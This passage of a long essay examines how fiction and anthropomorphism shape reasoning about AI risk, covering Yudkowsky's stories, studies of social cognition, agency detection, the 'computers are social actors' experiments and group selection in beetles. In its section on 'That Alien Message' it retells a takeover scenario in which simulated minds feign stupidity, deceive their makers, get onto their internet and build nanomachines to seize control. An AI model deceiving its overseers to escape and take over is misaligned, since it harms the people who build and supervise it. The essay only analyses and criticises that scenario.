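The first 98 bits raise the hypothesis to 20%, enough to make it worth arguing about, and the last nine take it to near-certainty. When a question has a huge number of possible answers, nearly all the work is finding a good candidate, and asking "The Matrix: Yes or No?" skips that work. Yudkowsky thinks people should begin by asking what they know and don't know, which questions matter, and how much room to leave for things nobody has thought of.

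The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the bits in *The Matrix*. The calculation also leaves out the thought that went into the film. A commenter in a later LessWrong discussion argued that an idea someone has thought of is more likely to be true than one nobody has, because even silly ideas are usually better than randomly generated ones. That seems right, but it may not help much. If the thinking behind a film were worth 60 bits, the odds of a 100-bit plot being true would still be about 1 to a trillion.

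A better objection is that people who mention *The Matrix* rarely mean that machines will keep us in capsules. They are probably asking something like "Could AI end up in control of us?" That question is far less specific and needs much less evidence to be worth discussing, so a charitable listener would answer it instead.

### Who chose the example?

Yudkowsky would worry that, even on this charitable reading, the film still shapes which questions people ask. *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies that defeat humanity after a long struggle, so they ask who would win and who ought to. They don't picture a superintelligence that wins too quickly for there to be a war. They also stop considering what other kinds of mind an AI might have (which he discusses in his writing on anthropomorphism), how much depends on the way people build it, and whether anybody might take the problem seriously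 and act on it.

Yudkowsky compares this to politics. In a debate about gun control, the gun lobbyist doesn't want the host to introduce him as a "shooting freak", and his opponent doesn't want to be introduced as a "victim disarmament advocate". Journalists ask Yudkowsky whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. He says this is like asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, since anyone who picks one has accepted that those are the choices.

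He is less convincing about the size of the effect. He points out that glimpsing a single word can shift people's probability estimates, and asks how much havoc a two-hour film might cause. That is a guess, and experiments with actual stories are a better way to test it.

He thinks the worst harm is that other people's imaginations stop us from using our own. He illustrates this with a passage from Robert Pirsig about a student who can't write anything about the town of Bozeman, because she keeps trying to recall things she has heard about it and doesn't realise she could look for herself. The passage is a slightly awkward source for this argument, since it comes from a book that is more or less a novel.

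### Having an idea and having a reason to believe it

A LessWrong post from January 2010, *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, accepts that stories provide little evidence but argues that they can provide insight. People can use this insight because, unlike a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power, they haven't already thought of every hypothesis. According to one account in the discussion, the main form of insight is a hypothesis that a reader had never considered but should have given some probability.

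Something like this happened to Ronald Reagan, by Harms's account. In the summer of 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenage hacker gets into a military supercomputer and almost starts a world war. He ordered a national security review, which found that the problem was much worse than he had thought, and the first federal directives and laws against hacking followed. The film prompted him to ask whether such a break-in was possible, but his evidence came from the review. If the review had found that the computers were safe, he would have had no reason to change anything, even though the film would have been the same.

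H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel and was very impressed, but thought of it only as fiction. He remembered it in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford said that getting power from the atom was hopeless, and set out to prove Rutherford wrong. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction took place nine years later. Wells had the general idea right, and Szilard was able to test it.

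Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same novel in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superhuman AI. Wells's bomb burned for days instead of exploding all at once, so readers would have been wrong to trust the details, but also wrong to dismiss the whole idea. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. If Roosevelt had first come across such bombs in Wells, he might have thrown the letter away as science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that fiction can mislead both people who assume it is true and people who assume it is false, so an argument about AI is no weaker for resembling *The Terminator*.

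Critics of fiction mostly advise ignoring it and analysing each technology on its own terms. This is easier for people who already have the ideas. In the 2010 discussion, one commenter said that in a sane world people would come up with the ideas by asking what could happen, not what setting would suit an entertaining story. The commenter saw this as the difference between the Terminator and the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Another commenter agreed that this approach would be ideal, but pointed out that most people would never have encountered certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies.

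Hanson argues in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that such studies are scarce because it's very hard to say anything rigorous about the more distant future, and because academics don't want to be confused with the sloppy, wishful thinkers who dominate the subject. Most of the discussion therefore takes place in science fiction. For AI, the shortage is less severe now, but the serious work doesn't always reach the public as an ordinary paper. Harms has met many laypeople who read all of *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, but would never have finished a technical paper half as long.

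The paperclip maximiser is also made up, but unlike the Terminator, it didn't have to entertain an audience. Its details serve only to show that an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone.

Readers may not be able to tell at first whether a book has given them an insight or a distraction. One commenter felt that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* had given them an amazingly useful perspective, but later decided it had mostly made them paranoid. The 2010 post leaves open whether there is a skill for telling insights from distractions.

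### In favour of detail

Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, defends the detail that the conjunction argument counts against stories. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he calls it "speculative specificity". An inventor can describe a new machine in general terms, but a novelist has to decide who owns it, who pays for it, whether it needs plugging in, and what happens if somebody drops food into it. On this view, good science fiction imagines the traffic jam as well as the car. Finn says science fiction's role is to explore, and admits that for every successful prediction there are "a zillion misses".

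He gives an example from law. His centre asked Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, to write a response to a short story by Paolo Bacigalupi. Calo said the story revealed an important connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. A lawyer can check whether that connection exists, however unlikely the plot was.

Finn also compares a story to a furnished room. Once an author has described a couch, all the story's readers can discuss where it should go. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that they should first have asked whether they wanted a couch. Finn guards against this problem by imagining two or three futures instead of one. That makes a single example less likely to limit the discussion, but the stories still aren't a forecast because they don't come with probabilities.

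A reader of *Making History Available* gave a narrower defense of detail, arguing that writing out a complete story shows that an idea doesn't contradict itself or depend on something absurdly implausible. But the reader thought this was weak evidence and that people overestimate it all the time. The evidence must be weaker still in films, which can cut to another scene whenever something wouldn't work.

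Harms's four other reasons for fiction's power have little to do with whether it is accurate. Readers are less defensive when an opinion belongs to a character. They will give a thriller 300 pages of attention. An author can stipulate an answer to an awkward question, such as whether today's AI models really seek power or are only playing a role, and then explore the consequences. And people respond more to what is cool or funny than to statistics. Harms concedes that all five reasons, except possibly the lowered defences, work equally well for falsehood. That exception looks doubtful, since a less defensive reader will also accept false ideas more easily.

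He advises novelists to highlight their own uncertainty by drawing readers' attention to an open question and letting them think about it before the story reveals what happens. This is probably as close as a novel can get to assigning probabilities to different outcomes. He believes that an author who does this can help readers reason well even when the author turns out to be wrong.

### Yudkowsky's own stories

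Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second. Each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, which gives a string of ones and zeros. The changes stop after 4,194,304 digits, or about seven weeks. The message is a single picture, and the next one arrives ten years later.

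By then the physicists have a theory that the pictures show a five-dimensional universe. The third picture forces them to revise it, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, they work out that the senders are rather dim creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word "rock", and that their own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer. The humans pretend to be stupid too, talk their way onto the creatures' internet, trick someone into mixing vials that produce microscopic machines, and take over. This takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans, a speed ratio of about 60 billion, or 6,000 times Critch's.

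Most readers will side with the humans before they realise that the humans represent the AI. But Yudkowsky states a moral narrower than the plot, which is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He also argues for this outside the story, on the grounds that each new bit of data can in theory be expected to eliminate up to half of the remaining probability, and that human science has never come close to that limit. He then claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

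The story introduced this claim, and readers have since argued about it as physics, without mentioning the aliens. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) considers a video in which two apples fall side by side at the same rate instead of moving towards each other. To a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, this is evidence against the idea that masses attract each other, unless the viewer supposes that something unimaginably heavy lies outside the picture. One reader replied that a superintelligence, or even a human being, would readily suppose that the world is bigger than the picture.

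The takeover doesn't follow from the efficient use of data, which doesn't imply that the creatures will be dim or will let the humans onto their internet without ever suspecting them. One viewer of the 2024 animated version complained that the humans have a whole universe in which to compute and run experiments, while an AI would have only what little people gave it. The creatures had also never met such minds before, whereas real developers will have dealt with many weaker AIs first. Developers might begin by warning a new AI that earlier ones tried to break into the internet and that they are watching it. Another viewer agreed that the analogy was poor but still thought the story was a reasonable intuition pump for why vastly superhuman AIs would be dangerous if they had the wrong goals.

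In Yudkowsky's story, the hardware melts whenever anyone builds a powerful AI, and he admits in an aside that he needs this device to keep human beings around. Readers can allow for a device they have been told about. But he includes no such aside about the creatures' gullibility, even though the plot depends on it much more.

A later and much longer work, *On Fleshling Safety*, started a sharper argument. In it, two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, debate whether creatures made of flesh could become a danger to machines. Klurl warns that they might, and gives examples of how they could turn out. When the robots reach the creatures' planet, they find present-day Earth, which closely matches Klurl's examples.

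One reader called this sleight of hand, especially since Yudkowsky's preface describes the work as nonfiction in a fictional frame. The plot makes Klurl look like a brilliant forecaster, but he is right only because his author knows about Earth. A defender replied that Earth is real, so examples from it can't be fictional evidence. The critic answered that a story in which somebody prays and then wins the lottery is fictional evidence for prayer, even though real people pray and win lotteries.

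The defender then offered a better test, which is whether the outcome is representative. The lottery story fails because far more people pray and lose. A story about someone who can't build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair, because classes usually help. Even a rare outcome does no harm if it doesn't favour the moral. A card player who wishes on a star for a royal flush and gets a full house has an unusual hand, but nobody will take it as evidence for wishing. The defender thought Klurl's lucky examples were harmless in this way, because Klurl says several times that he can't predict exactly what they will find. The critic pointed out that Klurl still acts on specific predictions, that they come true, and that the author could have shown some near misses or warned readers about the coincidence.

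The woodworking test works for woodworking because everybody knows roughly how often a class helps. Nobody knows how often building a superintelligence turns out well or badly, because there are no past cases to count. The two sides usually already disagree about whether an AI story's ending is representative, so people who share the author's view will find the story fair and everyone else will find it rigged.

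Dennett's method lets us test a story's argument by changing the ending, even if we don't know whether the conclusion is true. If the creatures in *That Alien Message* noticed the trick and switched off their computer, the argument about data would be just as strong, but the suggestion that a fast mind would escape would lose most of its force. That force must therefore have come from the plot. If Klurl and Trapaucius had landed among harmless creatures, Klurl's reasoning would be no worse, but most readers would think less of him.

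A story works as a thought experiment when readers can reason from the set-up to the conclusion themselves. If they accept the conclusion because of how the plot turned out, the story has given them no evidence for it, since the author chose the plot.

One LessWrong reader, who had given a talk on the subject at an academic conference on science fiction, thought fiction could help with open-ended questions, such as what kinds of risk there are and which values are at stake, but would mostly add bias to a discussion of particular safeguards. He considered famous stories especially risky, because they became famous for reasons other than resembling the world. He allowed for exceptions, such as a novel by Hannu Rajaniemi in which someone confines an AI by turning it into a quantum computation that breaks down if it interacts with anything outside. A physicist could work out whether that is possible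 without reading the rest of the book.

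## How people read other minds, and what happens when the other is a machine

Someone who has never seen a film about AI still has to guess what a machine will do, and will probably guess the way people guess about each other. Writers disagree about whether to trust that skill with machines. The answer depends partly on what the skill developed to do and how little it takes to trigger it.

In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked why apes are so intelligent. They reason impressively in laboratories, but he had never heard of a wild chimpanzee using its full powers of reasoning on a practical problem. He spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains, and they seemed to lead the simplest lives of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food, few predators, and little to do except eat, sleep and play. Since natural selection doesn't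 usually maintain abilities an animal has no use for, Humphrey proposed that apes and humans need their intelligence to deal with others of their own species.

Humphrey's example was Robinson Crusoe, whose life became really difficult only when Man Friday arrived. A companion, unlike fruit, might change his plans in response to what Crusoe does. Each man has to work out how the other will respond and what to do about that, like a chess player looking several moves ahead. An animal that is slightly better at outwitting its neighbours will tend to leave more offspring, making the next generation harder to outwit, a process Humphrey compared to a ratchet.

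He admitted that the evidence was thin. If he was right, species with more complicated societies should be more intelligent, but wolves may be less clever than their social lives would suggest, and orang-utans cleverer. There was also no agreed way to measure social complexity or intelligence. He wanted a laboratory test in which the subject has to deal with a partner that keeps adjusting to the subject's behaviour. He suggested using a computer-controlled "social robot" as the partner, and guessed that the subject would treat it as if it were alive.

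### Catching cheats

If intelligence developed for social life, people might reason better about each other than about abstract rules. Leda Cosmides tested a more specific version of this idea with the selection task, a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

In one version, a school clerk has to check the rule "If a student has a D rating, the documents must be marked with code 3." Each of four cards has a student's rating on one side and a code on the other, and the visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The clerk should turn over only the cards that could reveal a broken rule. These are the D, which might have the wrong code on its back, and the 7, which might have a D on its back. Most people choose D and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

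Now suppose a bouncer has to make sure anyone drinking beer is over 20. The cards show a beer, a Coke, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. The bouncer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Most people find this obvious, even though the puzzle has the same logical form as before, with the beer in place of the D and the 16-year-old in place of the 7.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange*, which presents the work of Cosmides's own group, reports that at most 25% of people find the right cards for most rules of this kind, but 65–85% do when breaking the rule means cheating by taking a benefit without meeting its conditions.

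Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, argued that the human mind includes procedures specialised for reasoning about exchanges. Cooperation can't last if cheats go unnoticed, so natural selection should have made people good at noticing them. Rival explanations were that people have more experience with some rules than with others, or that they learn a general pattern for permissions, such as "to do this, you must first do that". Her experiments included eight critical tests of her theory against these rivals, and she reported that all eight supported hers.

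The anthropologist Scott Atran, in *A cheater-detection module?*, objected that people also solve the puzzle when the rule tells someone what they *must* do, so success doesn't prove that people have a special faculty for catching cheats. Cosmides and her colleagues replied with experiments in which ordinary "must" rules did not help people solve it. They also reported that people stopped looking for violations when a violation would be accidental or wouldn't benefit the violator. *Does the selection task detect cheater-detection?* makes a more basic criticism, that the four-card puzzle is the wrong way to test the hypothesis, which "has in fact not yet been tested".

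Both sides of this dispute accept that people do better with the bouncer's problem, but they disagree about why. Whether the ability is inherited or learnt, describing a problem in terms of people can make it much easier to solve, which is one reason to describe an AI as an employee who might be cheating. But thinking about the bouncer helps with the clerk's problem only because the two puzzles have the same answer. If an AI would act differently from a dishonest employee, thinking about the employee will be easier but will lead to the wrong conclusion.

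### A bad-tempered triangle

Things that aren't human, and don't even have a face, can trigger this skill. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. In the film, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door.

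They asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened in the film, without any hint that the shapes might be alive. All but one described living creatures, usually people, though two women saw birds. The exception described the film almost entirely as geometry, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

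The experimenters told a second group of 36 to interpret the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. When asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said it was frightened or wanted to get away from the fight. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw a couple arguing over a child. Apparently people can see characters without a clear plot, but they may need one to agree about those characters.

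Viewers' agreement about the large triangle doesn't make their description true, because a piece of cardboard has no temper. Heider and Simmel were studying which movements led to which judgements, not whether the judgements were correct. They used words like "fight" and "chase" in their own description of the film because a purely geometrical one would have been too complicated. Someone who had watched half the film and decided the large triangle was a bully would probably predict the rest better than someone who had measured all the angles. The prediction would work because people had arranged the movements, not because the triangle had a mind.

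### The price of a false alarm

People may be quick to see agents, even where there are none, because missing a real one used to be more dangerous. An agent here means anything that acts towards a goal, such as a bear or another person. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argued that when one kind of error has regularly been more harmful than another, natural selection should favour a bias towards the less harmful one. *Religion and Morality*, a review of research on both subjects, describes how this reasoning applies to agents. Our ancestors risked more by missing a predator than by mistaking a rustling tree for one.

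Suppose somebody hears a rustle, and the probability that an agent made it is *p*. Running away from nothing costs *F*, the price of a false alarm, so running costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Ignoring a real agent costs *M*, the price of a miss, so staying costs *pM* on average. Running is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which means *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful, it makes sense to run when the probability of a bear is above 50%. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, the threshold drops to 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose bears cause five rustles in every hundred. Someone who runs every time is wrong 95 times but suffers only 95 units of harm, compared with 500 for someone who never runs.

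This shows that a tendency to over-detect agents could have been useful, but not that people have one. We have no measurements of *F* or *M* from the Pleistocene, and running from every noise would have left less time to eat. The formula also covers only when to act, not what to believe. A walker can run from the bushes while thinking the noise is probably the wind, and someone can thank a chatbot without thinking that anybody is there. McKay and Efferson, in *The subtleties of error management*, complain that the theory's supporters are vague about whether the bias is in belief or in behaviour. If it is only in behaviour, they say, the theory reduces to the ordinary principle of weighing consequences by their probabilities.

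Some psychologists of religion have proposed that the mind contains a "hyperactive agency detection device", which makes people see agents wherever the evidence is unclear and so helps explain belief in spirits and gods. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, say this idea has drawn strong criticism and no empirical support. Andersen (2019) instead proposes that people perceive agents that aren't there when they expect to find them and can't see or hear clearly.

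*I see moving people* (Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol, 2026) tested this on 74 people. Each display contained 12 moving dots, either marking the body of a walking person or scrambled, along with up to 192 other dots as visual noise. Half the displays contained a walker, but the experimenters told some participants to expect one 75% of the time and others 25% of the time. Those who expected more walkers reported more, and the difference was greatest when the noise was heaviest. Overall, though, people became more inclined to say there was no walker as the noise increased, whereas a hyperactive detector should have made them more inclined to say there was one.

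In the laboratory, unlike in the forest, missing a walker was no worse for participants than imagining one. When the two errors are equally bad, it makes sense to report a walker only if the chance that one is there is above 50%. The participants' caution in reporting walkers is therefore evidence against a detector that is always oversensitive, but much weaker evidence against one that becomes more sensitive when a predator might be near.

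The effect of expectations is more relevant to science fiction. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, a 2025 paper, mentions experiments in which people were told that images of pure noise might contain letters or faces, and reported seeing them over a third of the time. If expecting a face makes people see one, films may lead some viewers to see a scheming mind in a chatbot's ambiguous answer. Knowing about this influence may weaken it. In the walker experiment, the 26 people who guessed its purpose before the halfway point showed no clear effect of expectations, although this comparison was exploratory and the groups were small.

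A 2023 essay in The Conversation applies the argument about false alarms to chatbots. It accepts that the best way to beat a chess computer is to treat it as a rational agent that wants to win, an approach Dennett called the intentional stance. It attributes our habit of treating chatbots as people to evolution, and says that mistaking a tree for a bear does us no harm. But it also mentions a Belgian man who reportedly killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. If seeing a person in the chatbot played any part in his death, false alarms about machines can do serious harm, and a threshold for detecting minds that suits rustling bushes may be a bad one for conversation.

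### Why some people see more of a person

A low threshold can't explain why one man talks to his car and his neighbour doesn't. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that such differences depend on what people know and what they want. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar, especially if it seems to fit (elicited agent knowledge). They also want to predict what the things around them will do (effectance motivation) and to have company (sociality motivation).

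The theory predicts that lonely people will see more of a person in their pets, and that people with a strong need for control will anthropomorphise more. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley says that eyes or a voice can be enough to bring knowledge about humans to mind. He also describes a brain-imaging study in which thinking about objects activated the same regions that people use to infer what others are thinking. He concludes that people who say an object has a mind of its own may mean it as more than a metaphor. The scans can't show whether the object actually has a mind.

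A chatbot meets all three conditions because it uses language, is hard to predict, and can keep someone company at any hour. Heider and Simmel's triangles only moved. The theory also suggests that the tendency is limited in people who know a lot about how chatbots work, because they can reason from that knowledge as well as from themselves. Other people may have only fictional machines such as HAL or Samantha to draw on besides themselves.

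Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo (2010) point out in *Social Cognition Unbound* that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people let it influence them, hold it responsible for its actions, and think it deserves moral concern.

### Good manners towards a computer

In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers socially without meaning to. Their method, according to Schechtman and colleagues, was to take a reliable finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again. Reeves and Nass called the resulting theory "computers are social actors".

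The 1994 study that founded this line of research tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person is the one asking. Participants read 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer and took a 12-question test. The computer then displayed their results and praise for its own teaching. Ten people rated its performance on the same machine, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The average rating was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the first group were being polite to the computer.

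Reeves and Nass thought this happened because the human brain evolved when only living things behaved socially, and hasn't had time to adapt. They claimed that everyone responds this way, whatever their experience with computers. If so, the result should have been the same thirty years later.

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script, and the average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. Her sample had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, while the original result came from only 20 people. Heyselaar suggests that the effect depends on novelty. The students of the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, so a machine that taught them and commented on their answers was new.

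She also mentions a possible problem, which is that her participants might have been polite on both machines because people now tend to assume that computers are connected to each other. Her results fit this explanation well, since both of her groups gave ratings close to the original polite group's 5.6 and well above the 4.5 from the other room. But her participants were students in the Netherlands a generation later, and they could have liked the tutor a little more or less for other reasons. Repeating the study with a second machine that was plainly offline would help settle the question.

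*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that the effect is missing in adults aged 18–29 but still present in older adults, particularly those aged 43–51. It attributes the difference to familiarity. That fits the result for the younger adults, but a simple version of this explanation would predict the strongest effect in the oldest people, who met computers latest.

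*One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of everyday considerateness so that the other party was a robot. Participants were less considerate towards the robot than people are towards other people, even with the setting and objects changed to suit a robot.

Chatbots may be different because they are newer and give many more social signals than a desktop computer did in 1994, when the program called itself "this computer" and never "I". *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) expects the theory to apply to chatbots for both reasons. But Heyselaar describes a study in which people talked to a chatbot for three weeks and repeatedly rated it as they would a friend. They were enthusiastic at first, but their ratings of its intimacy, believability and likability fell with each conversation. That chatbot was older than the ones people use now, and people can also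 come to like a human acquaintance less in three weeks, so it is hard to say how much of the decline happened because it was a machine.

Some researchers have therefore revised the theory. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a version in which people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines, instead of borrowing the ones they use with each other. This would explain how someone used to chatbots could still treat them socially, but not quite as people.

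### Talk without a body

Sheila Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, doubts that familiarity will get rid of the response. She is interested in people who accept that the machine has no inner life but still apologise to a coding assistant for unclear instructions, or feel reassured when a chatbot "listens". She sets aside people who type "please" out of habit.

Her explanation is that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies that could be hurt and had to keep themselves alive, so people could safely treat it as a sign of such a creature. She argues that the apparent exceptions aren't real ones, because a puppet has a puppeteer, a recording has a speaker, and a character in a novel can't answer back unless the reader imagines it. A chatbot, however, can keep up a real conversation at human speed with no living speaker behind it.

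Macrine offers this as a theory, without new data, but its prediction conflicts with Heyselaar's. Heyselaar expects people to stop treating chatbots socially once chatbots are no longer new. Macrine expects the social response to depend on how fully a system reproduces the signals of a living speaker, regardless of what users believe about the system or how used to it they are. The desktop experiment can't decide between these predictions because the computer produced hardly any of those signals. A fairer test would compare how people who have used fluent chatbots for years react to a fluent version and a deliberately stilted one.

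Macrine assumes that chatbots have no inner life, which not everyone accepts, but her point about signals doesn't depend on that assumption. Even a chatbot with some kind of mind could produce human signals for reasons that no human has.

Humphrey thought social thinking goes wrong with things that can't respond. A gambler who keeps betting on red because he has lost on it so often is acting as if the wheel will eventually give in. But it can work on things that respond, even if they have no minds. A gardener adjusts his care as his roses respond to it, and Humphrey suspected that farming began when people mistakenly applied their social intelligence to plants. A chatbot responds to people much more than a rose does, so his warning about roulette wheels doesn't rule out treating a chatbot somewhat like a person.

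Treating a machine like a person may still be a mistake, because an automatic skill can be accurate only for the kind of agent it developed to deal with. A straight stick half under water looks bent, even to someone who knows why, because our eyes work as if light had travelled in a straight line. People who spear fish learn to aim below the fish they see, which works because water bends light in a regular way. When a colleague apologises for a mistake, we automatically assume that he remembers making it and will try not to repeat it. To know how far to correct that assumption for a chatbot, we would have to find out what it does after it apologises.

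## The case that anthropomorphism misleads

In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, published in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky starts from why people can predict each other. He doubts that they can learn to correct their guesses about AIs the way they learn to aim at a fish under water, because two AIs could have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia.

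### Why guessing works on people

Nobody understands the brain well enough to predict what a person will do from the state of their neurons. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky says that people instead use their own brain as a model of the other person's. To guess what an angry neighbour will do, you imagine being angry and believing what he believes, and notice what you would feel like doing. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference", and it works only if the neighbour's brain is built much like yours.

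Evolution makes it likely that members of a species share the same basic emotions. Suppose an emotion depends on ten genes and is useless without all ten, and that each gene occurs independently in half the population. The chance of having all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so a working emotion would rarely appear for natural selection to favour. If each gene occurs in 99% of the population, about 90% of animals have the full set. A complex adaptation therefore has to develop in steps. A gene that is useful by itself spreads to almost everyone, which makes a second gene that depends on it useful, and so on. By the end, nearly every member of the species has the same machinery, although individuals can still differ in small ways, as robins with wings of the same basic design differ in the smoothness of their feathers.

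Yudkowsky also says that people in every known culture feel joy, anger, fear and disgust, and show them with the same facial expressions. Psychologists dispute how universal the expressions are, but his argument depends only on people having similar underlying machinery.

An AI doesn't inherit the evolved machinery that humans share. Even a petunia is closer to us in this respect, because it shares an ancestor with us and its cells produce chemical energy in much the same way. Yudkowsky pictures a huge map of possible minds, where all of humanity fits in one tiny circle and AIs could be anywhere.

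If most possible minds are unlike ours, we have one less reason to expect an AI to resemble us, but that doesn't show that any particular AI will be different. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet most books aren't, because writers don't choose strings at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either. They now train language models on human writing, which some people think makes the models humanlike.

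### What the monster wants

Pulp science fiction magazines sometimes had a bug-eyed monster on the cover, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect has no obvious reason to want her. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the covers never showed a man carrying off a scantily clad giant bug. Yudkowsky doubts that the artists ever reasoned that all minds have the same tastes. They found the woman attractive and treated this as a property of hers, like her height, when it depends on who is looking at her. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this mistake the mind projection fallacy.

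Yudkowsky imagines how an artist might defend the picture. The artist argues that the monster may at first prefer hard shells, but when it meets women it will notice that soft skin is nicer and use its advanced technology to change its tastes. The artist no longer assumes that monsters like women, but now assumes that they would want to. Each step in an argument about another mind is a chance to make the same mistake.

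People can anthropomorphize a mind even when they know it is different from theirs. Yudkowsky cites a 1996 study by Barrett and Keil, whose participants firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, they described a God who was in one place and did one thing after another. Another group read the same stories with God replaced by Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, although less often. Some of this may come from storytelling, since a retelling has to put simultaneous events in some order. Still, people who say an AI isn't human may imagine it as human anyway.

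Science fiction fans call aliens that think like people "humans in funny suits." Even a creature made of crystal counts if it has the outlook of a modern English speaker. Yudkowsky found the Americans in *Psycho* (1960) more alien than most aliens he saw on television. He also predicts that the next AI to get angry on screen will have an angry human face. In *The Matrix*, Agent Smith, the program that hunts the heroes, is cool and expressionless at first, but later talks about his disgust with humanity and visibly feels it.

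When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, a reader objected that *Star Trek*'s stories are about humanity and were never meant to predict what aliens would be like. The objection defends the show well, but it is also a good reason not to use the show for predictions.

### The biologists and the beetles

Yudkowsky's best evidence that anthropomorphism leads to false predictions comes from biology. Magazine covers can't show this, because there are no real monsters to compare with the ones on the covers.

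Before 1966 several biologists, including V. C. Wynne-Edwards, believed that predators breed less than they could, so as not to eat all their prey. A group of restrained foxes would still have rabbits when greedier groups were starving. The trouble is that the rabbits one fox spares also feed the cubs of foxes that don't hold back. In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky gives the condition for restraint to spread:

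C/B < F_ST

C is what the fox loses through restraint, B is what the foxes around it gain, and F_ST is how closely related neighbouring foxes are on average. If a fox gives up one cub and saves two of its neighbours' cubs, C/B is a half, and the neighbours would have to be about as closely related as siblings. In a simulation he cites, both types survived when restraint reduced an animal's fitness by 3%, wholly altruistic groups did twice as well as wholly selfish ones, and each group had 25 members. When the groups had 50 members, or restraint reduced fitness by 6%, the selfish type took over completely.

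Restraint seemed natural to the biologists because it is the kind of solution that occurs to people. In *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, Yudkowsky asks what a tribe would do if food were about to run short. Somebody might suggest one child per couple, but it would never occur to anyone that they should all have as many children as possible and then eat each other's, especially the girls. Natural selection doesn't arrive at solutions in the same order as people, and it isn't affected by which ones they would find appalling.

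About ten years after the controversy, Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in his laboratory by repeatedly selecting flour beetles from the populations with the fewest adults. According to Yudkowsky, the adults ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of learning to breed less.

Yudkowsky leaves out half of the experiment that Wade (1976) describes in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*. Every 37 days, Wade selected some populations for small size and others for large size. He kept a third set as controls, to measure the effect of selection among individuals alone. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and groups selected for small size averaged 20. The control populations had fallen from more than 200 adults to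 about 50.

The large groups complicate Yudkowsky's argument. A beetle that eats another beetle's eggs gets a meal and has fewer competitors, so selection among individuals tends to favour cannibalism. Selecting for small groups favoured it too, but selecting for large groups probably worked against it, and those groups ended up more than three times the size of the controls. This suggests that group selection can produce something like restraint when a biologist applies it strongly enough.

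Some biologists draw that conclusion. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* reports that Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed the laboratory experiments and found that group selection had worked in every one. However, according to lecture slides from the University of Utah, most biologists doubt that group selection matters much in nature, although it was stronger in flour beetles than models predict. Yudkowsky himself mentions that the idea later returned in a very different form.

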